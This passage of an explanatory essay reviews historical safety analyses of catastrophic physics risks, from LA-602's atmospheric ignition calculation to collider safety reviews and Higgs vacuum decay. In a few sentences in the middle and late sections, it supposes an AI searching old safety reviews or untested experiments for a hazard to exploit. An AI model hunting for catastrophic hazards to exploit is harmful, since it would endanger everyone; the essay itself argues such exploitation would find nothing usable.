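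The physicists worried more about the hydrogen bomb that Teller wanted to build. Deuterium nuclei have only one unit of charge and cause little bremsstrahlung, so more of the energy could go into fast particles. But LA-602 concludes that even this bomb would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic meters to ignite the atmosphere. The largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, yielded 50 megatons, less than a four-hundredth of the energy needed for the sphere.

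If somebody did build a large enough bomb, the electrons in the hot air would also lose energy in another way. An X-ray crossing a wide region of hot air will probably hit an electron. The electron usually has more energy than the X-ray, so it loses some to the X-ray. This is called the inverse Compton effect, after the same Arthur Compton. It makes the electrons lose energy faster than they would through bremsstrahlung alone, and LA-602 estimates that it would stop the reaction within a few hundred meters.

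### What happens if the radiation can't escape

All of this assumes that radiation escapes from the hot air or at least carries energy away from the nuclei. A big enough fireball, however, would trap the radiation. The radiation would then reach the same temperature as the nuclei and electrons and stop draining their energy. This objection is serious because real fireballs are opaque. Wiescher and Langanke reproduce a photograph of the Trinity fireball 16 milliseconds after the explosion, when its opacity was holding the heat inside.

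LA-602 covers this case in one sentence, and *(Don’t fear) the strangelet* works it out in more detail. Trapped radiation has to be heated along with the matter, and hot radiation holds an enormous amount of energy. Its energy per cubic meter is *aT*⁴, where *a* is 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per cubic meter per kelvin to the fourth power, so doubling the temperature multiplies this energy by sixteen.

The fuel sets a limit on how much energy there is. A cubic meter of air contains about 4 × 10²⁵ nitrogen nuclei. If every one of them fused, they would release

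½ × 4 × 10²⁵ × 17.7 MeV ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ MeV ≈ 5.7 × 10¹³ joules

Setting this equal to *aT*⁴ gives *T* ≈ 1.7 × 10⁷ kelvin. The burning air could therefore heat the next layer of air to at most 17 million kelvin, even if it burned completely and no energy was lost.

A temperature of 17 million kelvin is slightly hotter than the center of the Sun, where hydrogen fuses slowly. But a hydrogen nucleus has one unit of charge and a nitrogen nucleus has seven, so the repulsion between two nitrogen nuclei is 49 times as strong. At this temperature, the repulsion reduces the rate of nitrogen fusion by a factor of roughly 10¹⁸⁰. The atmosphere contains only about 10⁴⁴ nitrogen nuclei, so even if all of it were this hot, we would not expect a single pair to fuse in the lifetime of the universe.

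This argument needs only the energy stored in nitrogen, the energy content of hot radiation and the strength of the electric repulsion between nuclei, all of which physicists knew well in 1946. It doesn't use the electron temperature or the bremsstrahlung rate, and it barely depends on the 2-barn cross-section, so a mistake in the first argument would not invalidate it. The two arguments do share one assumption, that nitrogen fusion is the reaction to worry about.

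### The doubts at the end of LA-602

The summary on the first page of LA-602 calls a chain reaction in air impossible, but the last page allows for a remote chance that the atmosphere could burn in some less simple way than the physicists had considered. It also warns that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred meters might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. The physicists wrote that the complexity of the argument, along with its lack of adequate experimental support, "makes further work on the subject highly desirable".

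Most of these doubts are missing from the project's official history. According to the history, "science and common sense" had assured the impossibility of igniting the atmosphere, although there was a "philosophic possibility" that some unknown process could destroy the Earth. Someone who read only the history, or only the summary of LA-602, would have thought the case against ignition was stronger than the physicists did.

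The experiments that the physicists had asked for came several years later, in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen, oxygen and similar nuclei fuse. Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who made the measurements, said that for security reasons nobody told him directly why they mattered. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the results showed that fusion was less likely than LA-602 had assumed. The first results came out in 1953, after the United States had already tested a hydrogen bomb, which produced a far larger explosion than earlier bombs.

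Wiescher and Langanke also describe a nitrogen reaction that LA-602 left out. Neutrons from a nuclear explosion turn nitrogen into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, and by the 1960s bomb tests had doubled carbon-14's share of the carbon in the air worldwide. The physicists missed this reaction because they were looking only for reactions that might spread, and this one can't, because it uses up a neutron without producing another.

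Bethe and Teller's colleagues may still have been overconfident. In a discussion under *Forestalling atmospheric ignition*, one commenter guesses that they put the chance of disaster at about one in 10¹⁶. Another replies that they got the right answer by reasoning too confidently from some wrong measurements, and that ignition would have been possible under a model not much further from theirs than the modern one is. This is a reasonable criticism of their confidence in 1942, when nobody had measured nitrogen fusion. It is a much weaker argument that the world came close to disaster, because even though a modest error could have pushed the safety factor below 1 at 10 MeV, Trinity would still have been too small by a factor of at least a million to heat enough air.

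In 1942 the physicists thought an atomic bomb might easily ignite liquid deuterium. Bethe said they later found it very difficult, although deuterium is one of the easiest fuels to burn. If experts struggled for years to ignite pure deuterium, they were very unlikely to ignite nitrogen by accident.

### Dudley's alarm and the search for an ocean that would burn

Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics at the University of Illinois Medical Center, raised the question again in November 1975 in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article called "The Ultimate Catastrophe." He warned that a nuclear explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the air and the hydrogen in the oceans, and he cited Buck's three in a million as the official estimate. He could not check LA-602 himself because it was still secret, and he wanted somebody to run the calculation again on a modern computer.

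Bethe replied in the same journal that there had never been any such probability. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote. According to Inside Science, Roger Batzel, the director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, sent the government a classified letter in which he reached the same conclusion and mocked Dudley's belief in "aether energy". Dudley then suggested that ordinary hydrogen nuclei might fuse in the ocean. The journal's editor answered that this would take temperatures and pressures like those inside the Sun.

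Bethe was right that the calculation gives a yes or a no. If energy losses exceed gains at every temperature, the air can't burn. But the calculation itself could be wrong, and the formula by Ord and colleagues includes the probability of that. By 1976 the calculation was very likely correct, because physicists had measured the fusion of nitrogen directly and had watched hundreds of explosions, some thousands of times more powerful than Trinity. In 1942 Bethe had only the theory, which couldn't support a claim as strong as "simply impossible".

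Dudley got something close to the computer study he wanted when Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of Livermore published a much more thorough analysis in *Physical Review A* in 1979. They asked what conditions a layer of air or water would have to meet for a nuclear burn to spread through it indefinitely, which was a more general question than the one LA-602 addressed. They considered burns in which the radiation is about as hot as the matter, which correspond to the trapped radiation described above, and burns in which the matter is much hotter, which correspond to the escaping radiation. They concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain either kind of burn under any circumstances.

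They also calculated that the ocean would need one deuterium atom for every 300 ordinary hydrogen atoms, about twenty times as many as it has, for a nuclear burn to spread through it. Starting the burn would then take an explosion of 20 million megatons, or 400,000 Tsar Bombas. By one estimate, the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs released several times more energy than that.

This result is more informative than a bare statement that the ocean is safe, because it includes the size of the margin and the quantity that the margin depends on. The amount of deuterium in seawater is an accident of the Earth's history, but chemists have measured it many times and nobody could raise it twentyfold across an ocean. Even a reader who distrusts the details can see that an error of 10 or 20 per cent would not matter. LA-602's minimum of 1.6 is much less reassuring in this respect.

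### The error that an AI helped to find

In 2026 djbinder tried to reproduce the calculation in LA-602 with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but could not get the report's minimum safety factor of 1.6. *(Don’t fear) the strangelet* attributes the discrepancy to an incorrect curve in LA-602 relating the temperature of the nuclei to the temperature of the electrons. LA-602 gives a correct formula for this relation, but the curve doesn't match it, and Konopinski, Marvin and Teller used the curve to calculate the safety factor. djbinder doesn't know how the mistake happened.

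The error had made the danger look greater than it was. With the correct temperatures, the minimum safety factor is higher than 1.6. Standard modern formulas for the two rates give a minimum of roughly 2 if we keep the 2-barn assumption. At a nuclear temperature of 4 MeV, for example, the electrons reach only about 0.3 MeV. Each nitrogen nucleus then gains about 0.8 MeV per microsecond from fusion and loses about 1.7 MeV through radiation.

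djbinder went on to recalculate the curve under three assumptions about the cross-section. The first keeps it at 2 barns at every energy, and the second reduces it in the way that LA-602 does. The third uses a more accurate treatment of the barrier and lowers the maximum to about 1 barn, which is closer to what physicists have measured for nuclei of similar size. For each assumption, djbinder calculated the radiation in two ways, once with the method in LA-602 and once with a fuller treatment from 1995. All six curves stay above 1 at every temperature, and the more realistic versions give larger margins.

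The mistake had stood for eighty years, but hardly anyone could have found it in the first 33 because the government did not declassify LA-602 until 1979. After that, anyone could have caught it without new physics, by plotting the formula and comparing the result with the printed curve. Probably few people had a reason to try, since Weaver and Wood had just published a better analysis and the bombs had already gone off.

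The episode suggests that errors in a safety review can go unnoticed for a long time, even when the review is famous and concerns the end of the world. It is also a small example of how AI changes the checking of such reviews. Redoing an old calculation line by line used to take an expert days of dull work with little chance of reward, and a model can now do much of it with little human effort. An AI could go through every old safety review like this, either to correct the mistakes or to exploit them.

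An AI would have had nothing to exploit in this case. Even if the error had gone the other way, and the true safety factor had been 0.8 at 10 MeV, an AI that discovered this would have gained very little. It would still have needed to put more than 20,000 megatons of heat into a ball of air just over 100 meters across, and the reaction would have had to continue despite cooling from the inverse Compton effect. Once the fireball grew large enough to trap its own radiation, it would have cooled to 17 million kelvin or less and the reaction would have stopped.

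## What collider safety reviews can and cannot rule out

Physicists could calculate whether air would burn because they knew what air is made of. With particle accelerators, they worried about forms of matter that nobody had seen and no theory could describe reliably. They therefore relied heavily on evidence from the harmless collisions that happen in nature all the time.

### The fear at the Bevalac

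In 1974 Tsung-Dao Lee and Gian-Carlo Wick suggested that nuclei under enough pressure might turn into a much denser and possibly more stable kind of matter. Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory was then joining two older accelerators to make the Bevalac, which would smash nuclei together and might produce this matter. Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, recalls a joke about how to identify it. It would absorb its surroundings, grow until it was visible and drop to the floor, where somebody could weigh it. But anything that dense would fall through the floor, sink to the center of the Earth and keep growing. Simple estimates suggested that it could consume the planet in seconds.

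The laboratory looked into this when the Bevalac was already colliding light nuclei. In January 1978, before an upgrade that would let the machine accelerate uranium, a committee of seven that included Lee and the Nobel laureate Luis Alvarez met for a day and a half. They agreed unanimously that the machine would not make such matter, and a one-page note from May 1979 gives their reasons. To grow, the matter would have to be more stable than any known nucleus and have no electric charge, since a charge would repel other nuclei. Cosmic rays had also been striking the Moon at similar energies for billions of years without destroying it.

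The laboratory never circulated the note widely, and when Kapusta asked for a copy, the director's office had no record of it. The note doesn't estimate how many collisions between heavy nuclei the Moon has undergone. But the comparison with the Moon suited the Bevalac in one respect, because the machine fired its beam at a stationary target, just as cosmic rays hit stationary ground. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) would collide two beams head-on, and this difference caused much of the later trouble.

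### How the cosmic-ray argument works

Cosmic rays are protons and heavier nuclei from space, and the fastest have far more energy than any accelerator can supply. The cosmic-ray argument is that an experiment is safe if these particles have already caused the same collisions many times without disaster. Ord and colleagues credit Piet Hut and Martin Rees with first using this argument, in 1983. The Berkeley committee had used a simple version earlier, but Hut and Rees did the calculations.

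Hut and Rees asked whether a collider could trigger vacuum decay. The decay would spread at almost the speed of light, so if a collision had triggered it long ago anywhere in the visible universe, it would probably have reached us by now. Jaffe and colleagues updated their estimate for RHIC and found that cosmic rays had caused about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at comparable energies in that region.

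If each collision has a probability *p* of starting a disaster, the chance that *N* natural collisions all pass harmlessly is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, or about e⁻ᵖᴺ when *p* is small. If *pN* were 3, this chance would be only 5 per cent, so a harmless record makes any *p* much larger than 1/*N* implausible. An experiment with *n* collisions then carries a risk of at most about *n*/*N*. For RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, the limit is 2 × 10⁻³⁶. Gold nuclei, which RHIC would actually use, are much rarer in cosmic rays, so the limit for them was higher, but still only 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

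The comparison depends on how concentrated the energy is. Jaffe and colleagues point out that hitting a fastball involves far more total energy than colliding two gold nuclei. But producing anything new requires packing the energy into a very small volume, and cosmic rays do this at least as well as colliders.

### What the Moon's survival shows about RHIC

The RHIC review team consisted of Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Frank Wilczek. Wilczek's remark about strangelets, in a reply to readers' letters in *Scientific American*, had led to the newspaper stories. The team considered black holes and vacuum decay, but spent most of its effort on strangelets.

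A strangelet would consume only the body it settled in, so the reviewers needed a body that many heavy nuclei had struck. They chose the Moon because it has no atmosphere to absorb cosmic rays and about 1.2 per cent of the nuclei in its surface are iron. Gold is very rare both in cosmic rays and on the Moon, so their best limits used iron instead.

Over five billion years, cosmic-ray iron nuclei have struck iron on the Moon about 2 × 10²² times at energies equivalent to RHIC's. But most strangelets made this way would probably break up. When a cosmic ray hits a nucleus at rest, its momentum carries the products forward, often at nearly the speed of light, and they crash into other nuclei before they can stop. At RHIC, the beams' momenta cancel, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest. By the reviewers' formula, a strangelet with 20 baryons and a charge of −1 has about a one-in-six chance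 of stopping intact if it starts at a tenth of the speed of light, and less than a one-in-a-thousand chance if it starts at a fifth.

Nobody knew how fast strangelets would emerge, so the reviewers tried four assumptions. They then assumed that a strangelet was only a millionth as likely to survive on the Moon as at RHIC, which was more pessimistic than any of the four results. This leaves the equivalent of 2 × 10¹⁶ RHIC collisions on the Moon. Dividing RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions by this number gives a risk of at most one in 100,000 over the machine's ten-year program.

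The table shows how much the answer depends on which collisions count. "Gold" includes all nuclei with more than 70 protons, and the lower energy is that of an older accelerator at Brookhaven.

| Collision on the Moon | Energy | Number in 5 billion years | Number after allowing for breakup | Limit on the risk from RHIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron | Lower | 10²⁸ | 10²² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Iron on iron | RHIC's | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
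| Gold on iron | Lower | 10²³ | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Gold on iron | RHIC's | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹¹ | None |
| Gold on gold | Either | Too few | Too few | None |

Jaffe and colleagues preferred the limit in the top row because they thought strangelets were more likely to form at lower energies. At RHIC's own energy, the limit is only one in 100,000, which corresponds to about 60,000 expected deaths. That figure is an upper limit, not an estimate of the danger, but it means the Moon's survival alone is not enough to meet a strict safety standard.

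### The loopholes that Kent found

Adrian Kent pointed out that iron might be a poor substitute for gold. If only collisions between two very heavy nuclei make dangerous strangelets, the Moon's survival is no evidence of safety, however fast the strangelets move. Kent complained that the reviewers had mentioned this in their analysis but not when they summarized their conclusions.

Dar and colleagues had already noticed that if collisions produce strangelets only at low speed relative to the center of the collision, essentially none made on the Moon would survive, but all of those made at RHIC could. They therefore considered collisions in space between two cosmic rays with nearly equal energies and opposite directions. A strangelet made this way would drift slowly through the gas between the stars, end up in a new star and eventually destroy it in an explosion resembling a supernova.

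Dar and colleagues calculated that a star like the Sun, which forms from about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimeters of gas, would have a probability of 10¹⁶ × *p* of containing such a strangelet, where *p* is the chance that a single RHIC collision makes a slow one. In a galaxy of 25 billion stars, this would cause about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × *p* explosions a year. Astronomers see about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy. Dar and colleagues assumed that strangelets could add at most half that number unnoticed, so *p* had to be below 10⁻¹⁹. RHIC planned 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, which gives their limit of 2 in a billion per year.

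Kent found several ways in which this argument could fail too:

- Strangelets might be more fragile than Dar and colleagues assumed. They took a tenth of the speed of light as the highest speed at which a strangelet would survive a collision. If the true figure is a hundredth, the limit is a thousand times weaker.
- Strangelets might decay too soon. Interstellar gas is so thin that a strangelet would take millions of years to join a star, but in a laboratory it would meet a nucleus almost at once. One that lasted between a millionth of a second and a million years could destroy the Earth, yet almost all those made in space would vanish without a trace.
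- Strangelets might become harmless when they absorb hydrogen, the most common element in space, but keep growing when they absorb the heavier nuclei found on Earth.

The lunar argument would still apply to short-lived strangelets, because a strangelet on the Moon would also meet a nucleus at once. Both arguments would fail only if strangelets were short-lived or had another property on Kent's list, and also formed only from very heavy nuclei or only at low speed. Jaffe and colleagues considered such combinations contrived. But in the revised version of their review they conceded that there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit", and they relied on the theoretical reasons to doubt that dangerous strangelets exist or that RHIC could make them.

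RHIC's results later narrowed some of these gaps. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) reports that RHIC also collided copper nuclei, which are close in size to iron nuclei, and that the same model predicted the mix of particles from both copper and gold. The products' speeds were spread at least as widely as the lunar argument had assumed. These measurements make iron a more credible substitute for gold, but they involve only ordinary particles, and a strangelet might behave differently.

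### The flaw that the RHIC reviewers missed

Kent published his loopholes within months of RHIC's first collisions. But Ord and colleagues cite a different flaw, an observation selection effect, which they say went unnoticed until RHIC had run for five years. Hut and Rees had treated our existence as evidence that cosmic rays were unlikely to trigger vacuum decay. But only worlds that have survived contain anyone to examine the record, so observers would find a harmless record however likely vacuum decay was.

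The size of this bias depends on how many people would survive the disaster. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses the example of a huge volcanic eruption. Let *P* be the probability that the eruption happened and *Q* the probability that humanity would survive it. Among worlds that still have people, the share with an eruption in their past is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

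If *P* is one half and *Q* is one in a hundred, the share is about 1 per cent. People who estimated the danger from their own history alone would underestimate it by a factor of about fifty. If *Q* is zero, as with vacuum decay, their history provides no evidence about the danger.

The flaw weakened the arguments about strangelets much less. If strangelets were destroying distant stars, astronomers on Earth would be alive to see the explosions. The Moon is a less clear case, because its explosion might also have destroyed life on Earth.

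Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the flaw and tried to repair it in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005). For strangelets and black holes, they looked at bodies that could have been destroyed without affecting us. The other planets in the solar system have survived for 4.6 billion years, many stars for more than 10 billion, and astronomers have seen planets pass in front of other stars.

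Vacuum decay needed a different approach, because we could never see it destroy another place before it reached us. Tegmark and Bostrom used the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If such disasters strike any given region of space once every τ years on average, the chance that a region is still intact at time *t* is exp(−*t*/τ). If τ were short, most observers would therefore live on planets that formed early. With a τ of one billion years, for example, a region would be about 60 times as likely to survive until 5 billion years after the Big Bang as until 9.1 billion.

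"Is a doomsday catastrophe likely?" (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) compares Earth's formation date with an estimate of when habitable planets form. It finds, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that the risk of a natural catastrophe destroying the planet is below about one in a billion per year. The RHIC review suggested that natural collisions would cause such disasters at least a thousand times as often as colliders would, so the paper puts the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year.

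Kent objected to this too, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*. A strangelet or an asteroid can destroy a planet only after the planet has formed, so planets that formed late are just as likely as early ones to survive for any given time afterward, and their ages are no evidence about the risk. The argument works only for disasters, such as vacuum decay, that could also have struck before the planet formed. In the revised version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and rely on the Earth's formation date only for vacuum decay.

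Kent also rejected the factor of a thousand. Under the RHIC review's most cautious assumptions, the factor is only about ten, which would weaken the limit to one in 10 billion. Nobody had shown that those assumptions had much less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of being right.

### Why black holes at the Large Hadron Collider needed a new argument

When a cosmic ray with energy *E* hits a proton at rest, the energy available to make new particles is about √(2*mE*), where *m* is the proton's mass expressed as energy. Most of the rest goes into the forward motion of the products. A cosmic ray needs about 100,000 trillion electronvolts (TeV) to match the 14 TeV of a collision at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC).

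About 250,000 cosmic rays strike the Earth every second with enough energy to produce collisions at least as energetic as the LHC's. Ellis and colleagues, who wrote the LHC's safety review for CERN, estimated that more than 3 × 10²² have struck since the Earth formed. About 10¹⁷ collisions were expected in each of the LHC's two main detectors, so the Earth has undergone the equivalent of the whole LHC program about 100,000 times.

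The comparison with cosmic rays is strong for anything the Earth would stop, such as a magnetic monopole, which loses energy very quickly as it passes through matter. It is much weaker for uncharged black holes. One made by a cosmic ray would travel at almost the speed of light, hit about one particle on its way through the Earth, and leave. But some made at the LHC might move slower than 11 kilometers per second, the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity, and stay inside the planet.

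Johnson recounts that the reasons for dismissing the risk from black holes had already changed several times. In 1999 the RHIC reviewers calculated that gravity in a gold collision would be about 10²² times too weak to form a black hole, and expected no accelerator in the foreseeable future to come close. Two years later, two teams of theorists showed that the LHC might make black holes if space had extra dimensions. CERN answered in 2003 that the holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, but in 2004 a pioneer of the theory of evaporation questioned whether the theory was right. CERN's 2008 review still used evaporation as one argument and added others that didn't depend on it.

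Johnson suggests this pattern could mean that the physicists were looking for reasons to support a fixed conclusion. It could also mean that they took each objection seriously and did more work. In either case, experts had confidently ruled something out for the foreseeable future, and within two years other experts found an exception by changing one assumption about gravity.

Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano worked out the new argument in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. They began with charged black holes, which would be common because the quarks that collide to make them are charged. Matter slows charged objects in a well-understood way. The Earth would stop charged black holes with masses up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop much heavier ones. If these black holes were dangerous, those made by cosmic rays would have destroyed the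 Earth or the Sun long ago. We could not have observed that outcome, so our own survival is biased evidence. The survival of other stars like the Sun is the same kind of evidence without that bias.

A dangerous black hole would therefore have to be both neutral and stable. That combination is odd because the process that would remove its charge relies on much the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation. Giddings and Mangano assumed that such a black hole could exist anyway and asked how fast it would grow.

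How fast a black hole inside the Earth would grow depends on the distance below which extra dimensions make gravity stronger than usual. If this distance is less than about 20 nanometers (billionths of a meter), the black hole would grow too slowly to matter before the Sun dies. If it is greater, the black hole might grow faster. But white dwarfs, the dense remains of burned-out stars, could stop even neutral black holes made by cosmic rays. If the distance were above about 1.5 nanometers, those black holes would have destroyed white dwarfs that have lasted a billion years or more. The two ranges together cover every possible distance, so any black holes that could endanger the Earth would also have destroyed these white dwarfs.

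Where they were uncertain, Giddings and Mangano assumed that black holes would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in the stars. They also considered neutron stars, which are even denser but have magnetic fields strong enough to interfere with incoming cosmic rays. Some neutron stars, however, have an ordinary companion star. Cosmic rays could strike the companion and make neutral black holes, which would fly into the neutron star unaffected by its magnetic field.

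The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga objected in August 2008, shortly before the LHC started. He described a black hole that would absorb matter and give off Hawking radiation at the same time, and whose radiation might do great damage on Earth even if the black hole grew too slowly to destroy white dwarfs. Later that month, Giddings and Mangano replied in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008) that this scenario was inconsistent. Johnson notes that they answered only some of Plaga's arguments. In 2009 Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms, whose model Plaga had used, published new calculations with a colleague and argued against catastrophic black hole growth at the LHC.

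The survival of white dwarfs rules out black holes that would consume a star. Even if Plaga's calculation was wrong, his objection showed that ruling out black holes that would do other kinds of damage requires a separate argument.

The LHC also collides lead nuclei, and for these the supernova argument about strangelets is much weaker. Dar and colleagues calculated that cosmic rays with enough energy are so rare that the safety margin shrinks by a factor of about 50,000, which would raise their limit from 2 in a billion per year to about 1 in 10,000 per year. Ellis and colleagues relied instead on RHIC's measurements, which suggested that the LHC would be even less likely than RHIC to make strangelets. The LHC's collisions are at least as hot and leave fewer surplus protons and neutrons in any one place to form a strangelet.

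### Colliders that nobody has built yet

CERN has also studied a successor to the LHC, the Future Circular Collider, which could eventually collide protons at about 100 TeV. The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025) has a volume on accelerators, infrastructure and safety. But nobody seems to have published, in 2025 or 2026, a full review of catastrophic risks like the one CERN commissioned for the LHC. The proton collider is still decades away, so there is time to write one.

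An earlier study, *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (2016), examined whether 100 TeV collisions could produce stable black holes and warned that the case differs significantly from the LHC's. A cosmic ray would need an energy of about 5 million TeV to match such a collision, and cosmic rays that energetic are thousands of times rarer than those that match the LHC.

The composition of the most energetic cosmic rays also matters. A proton with an energy of 100 million TeV, close to the highest ever observed, would collide with a proton at rest at about 430 TeV. But an iron nucleus with the same energy divides it among 56 protons and neutrons, so each would collide at only about 58 TeV. In 2008 Giddings and Mangano treated heavy nuclei as a worst case that went against the evidence. Measurements at the Pierre Auger Observatory in Argentina have since suggested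 that the most energetic cosmic rays are mostly heavier than protons.

Collisions between two cosmic rays can reach much higher energies. *Astrophysical Neutrino Sources as Colliders* (2026) calculates that two cosmic rays with only 100 TeV each would collide at about 140 TeV, though such collisions are rare. *Cosmic Colliders in Binary Blazars Probing Ultra-High-Energy Particle Physics* (Galanti, 2026) proposes that protons could collide at up to 10 million TeV when two giant black holes orbit each other and the jets of particles they emit nearly line up.

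Neither paper is about safety, and astronomers have not yet confirmed that Galanti's colliders exist. If the colliders do exist, they could extend the cosmic-ray argument to energies well beyond those of any planned machine, but only for disasters that would be visible from Earth or would spread here. We would probably not notice a strangelet consuming a small object in a distant galaxy, and the problem of observation selection would arise again for vacuum decay.

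### Conditions that nature has never produced

The cosmic-ray argument can't cover an experiment that creates conditions found nowhere in nature. Tegmark and Bostrom accept that their figure for colliders applies only if equivalent events happen more often in nature than in colliders, and that their method does not cover disasters that become possible only with a new technology.

In 2021 physicists in Germany cooled a cloud of rubidium atoms to 38 trillionths of a kelvin, far below the temperature of the Boomerang Nebula, the coldest known natural place. As far as anyone knows, no matter had ever been that cold outside a laboratory, so there was no natural record to show that the experiment was safe.

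Such a case needs other arguments. Cooling removes energy, so a disaster would need fuel that the atoms already contained, and djbinder's inventory of fuels applies at any temperature. Cold also makes fusion harder. A reaction that needed extreme cold would stop at the edge of the cloud, or sooner if its own heat ended it. To spread further, it would have to produce a substance that could convert warm matter. That possibility is harder to dismiss in general, because such a substance might be stable at room temperature even if only extreme cold could create it.

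In 2008, some people worried that the liquid helium cooling the LHC's magnets, about 90 tons of it at 1.9 kelvin, might explode. They had heard of the "bosenova", a 2001 experiment in which a small cloud of ultracold rubidium atoms collapsed and then burst outward. The physicists Malcolm Fairbairn and Bob McElrath explained that the experimenters had used a magnetic field to make the rubidium atoms attract each other. Helium atoms repel each other, and their structure prevents a magnetic field from changing this. This argument didn't rely on a natural precedent, but it worked only because somebody had proposed a specific mechanism that physicists could check.

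Physicists also approached these temperatures gradually. They liquefied helium at about 4 kelvin in 1908 and reached less than a millionth of a kelvin in 1995. A danger that increased smoothly as the temperature fell would probably have caused small accidents along the way, but one with a sharp threshold, like the critical mass of uranium, might not have.

An AI looking for a hidden hazard would therefore have little reason to start with ordinary two-particle collisions. For vacuum decay, the most important untested case is a device that brings a huge number of particles together at once.

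## Whether vacuum decay could be triggered on purpose

In djbinder's inventory of fuels, vacuum decay is the most plausible new runaway process. Someone could start it only if our vacuum can decay at all and a machine could change a small region of space enough for the decay to continue by itself.

### How a bubble of new vacuum would grow

Physicists call space without particles a vacuum, but fields still fill it. In a vacuum, any small change to these fields raises the energy. More than one state of the fields could have this property. The one with the lowest energy is the true vacuum, and any other is a false vacuum. A false vacuum is like a hollow partway down a hillside. A ball in the hollow stays there unless something pushes it over the rim, in which case it rolls to the bottom and releases energy. Physicists call a false vacuum metastable because it can last for a very long time but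 not forever.

A false vacuum would decay through bubbles, much as a fizzy drink loses its gas. Gregory (2023), in *Primordial Black Holes and Higgs Vacuum Decay*, explains the process with a "Goldilocks bubble" that has to be just the right size. The wall of the bubble costs energy and the volume inside releases it, so a bubble of radius *R* changes the total energy by

4π*R*²σ − (4π/3)*R*³ε

where σ is the energy in each unit of the wall's area and ε is the energy released by each unit of volume. A small bubble has a lot of wall for its volume, so it shrinks and disappears. The total cost is highest at *R* = 2σ/ε, the critical radius. Beyond that, further growth releases more energy than it costs, and the wall accelerates to almost the speed of light.

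At one and a half times the critical radius, the energy needed to form the bubble's wall equals the energy released inside it. A bubble of this size could appear in empty space through quantum tunneling, without any energy from outside, but the chance is extremely small. To trigger vacuum decay on purpose, someone would have to make a bubble of at least the critical size.

### Why our vacuum may be metastable

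The main reason to suspect that our vacuum is false comes from the Higgs field, which gives other particles their mass. Its strength today is about 246 GeV (a GeV is a billion electronvolts). A much stronger Higgs field would store about λ*h*⁴/4 of energy per unit volume, where *h* is the field's strength and λ measures how strongly the field acts on itself.

The top quark, the heaviest known particle, makes λ fall as the field strength *h* increases. Physicists calculate the starting value of λ from the mass of the Higgs particle, 125 GeV. How fast λ falls depends largely on the top quark's mass, about 173 GeV. With the best current measurements, λ becomes negative when *h* reaches roughly 10 billion GeV. The stored energy peaks near that strength and then drops below its present value, so a strong enough Higgs field would be more stable than the present one.

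The measured masses put our universe close to the boundary between stable and metastable, and a slightly lighter top quark would make the vacuum stable. In *Destroying the universe*, djbinder gives a 90 per cent chance that the true masses imply metastability. The calculation also assumes that the Standard Model still works at energies nearly a million times higher than the Large Hadron Collider's, or at least that no undiscovered particle stabilizes the vacuum. djbinder gives this an 80 per cent chance, partly because indirect searches have found almost no sign of such particles. Together, these figures give about a 70 per cent chance that the vacuum is metastable.

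Even a metastable vacuum would almost certainly outlast the stars. The universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. Gregory cites a half-life of about 10¹³⁸ years for the vacuum, and Andreassen, Frost and Schwartz (2018) calculated with 95 per cent confidence that its lifetime is more than 10⁵⁸ years.

### Why 500 joules are not enough

Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, calculated what a machine would have to produce. The Higgs field inside the bubble must exceed its value at the peak, and the bubble must be wide enough to grow. The lowest-energy bubble that meets both conditions contains about 500 joules, enough to lift a 50-kilogram weight by a meter, and is less than a billionth as wide as a proton.

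The difficulty is getting the energy into the right form. The bubble is a smooth, strong field, which in quantum terms consists of about 1,000 Higgs particles in one coordinated state, each with an energy of about a billion GeV. Two particles colliding with enough total energy would almost always produce a spray of other particles instead. Strumia found that the chance that they would make the bubble is of the order of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴³⁴, which is comparable to the chance of spontaneous decay.

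Some theorists had suggested a way around this, called Higgsplosion. In the usual approximate calculations, the number of ways to produce *N* Higgs particles grows so quickly with *N* that a collision might produce a thousand of them easily. But the predicted rate becomes large only where the approximation stops being reliable. In a 2022 calculation that avoided this problem, the rate stayed exponentially small.

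Colliding many particles at random would not trigger the decay either, because it would produce heat. Particles get their mass from the Higgs field, so strengthening the field in a hot region would make all the particles there heavier, which takes energy. Heat therefore helps hold the field at its present strength, and the decay remains exponentially unlikely at every temperature. Dense matter has the same stabilizing effect.

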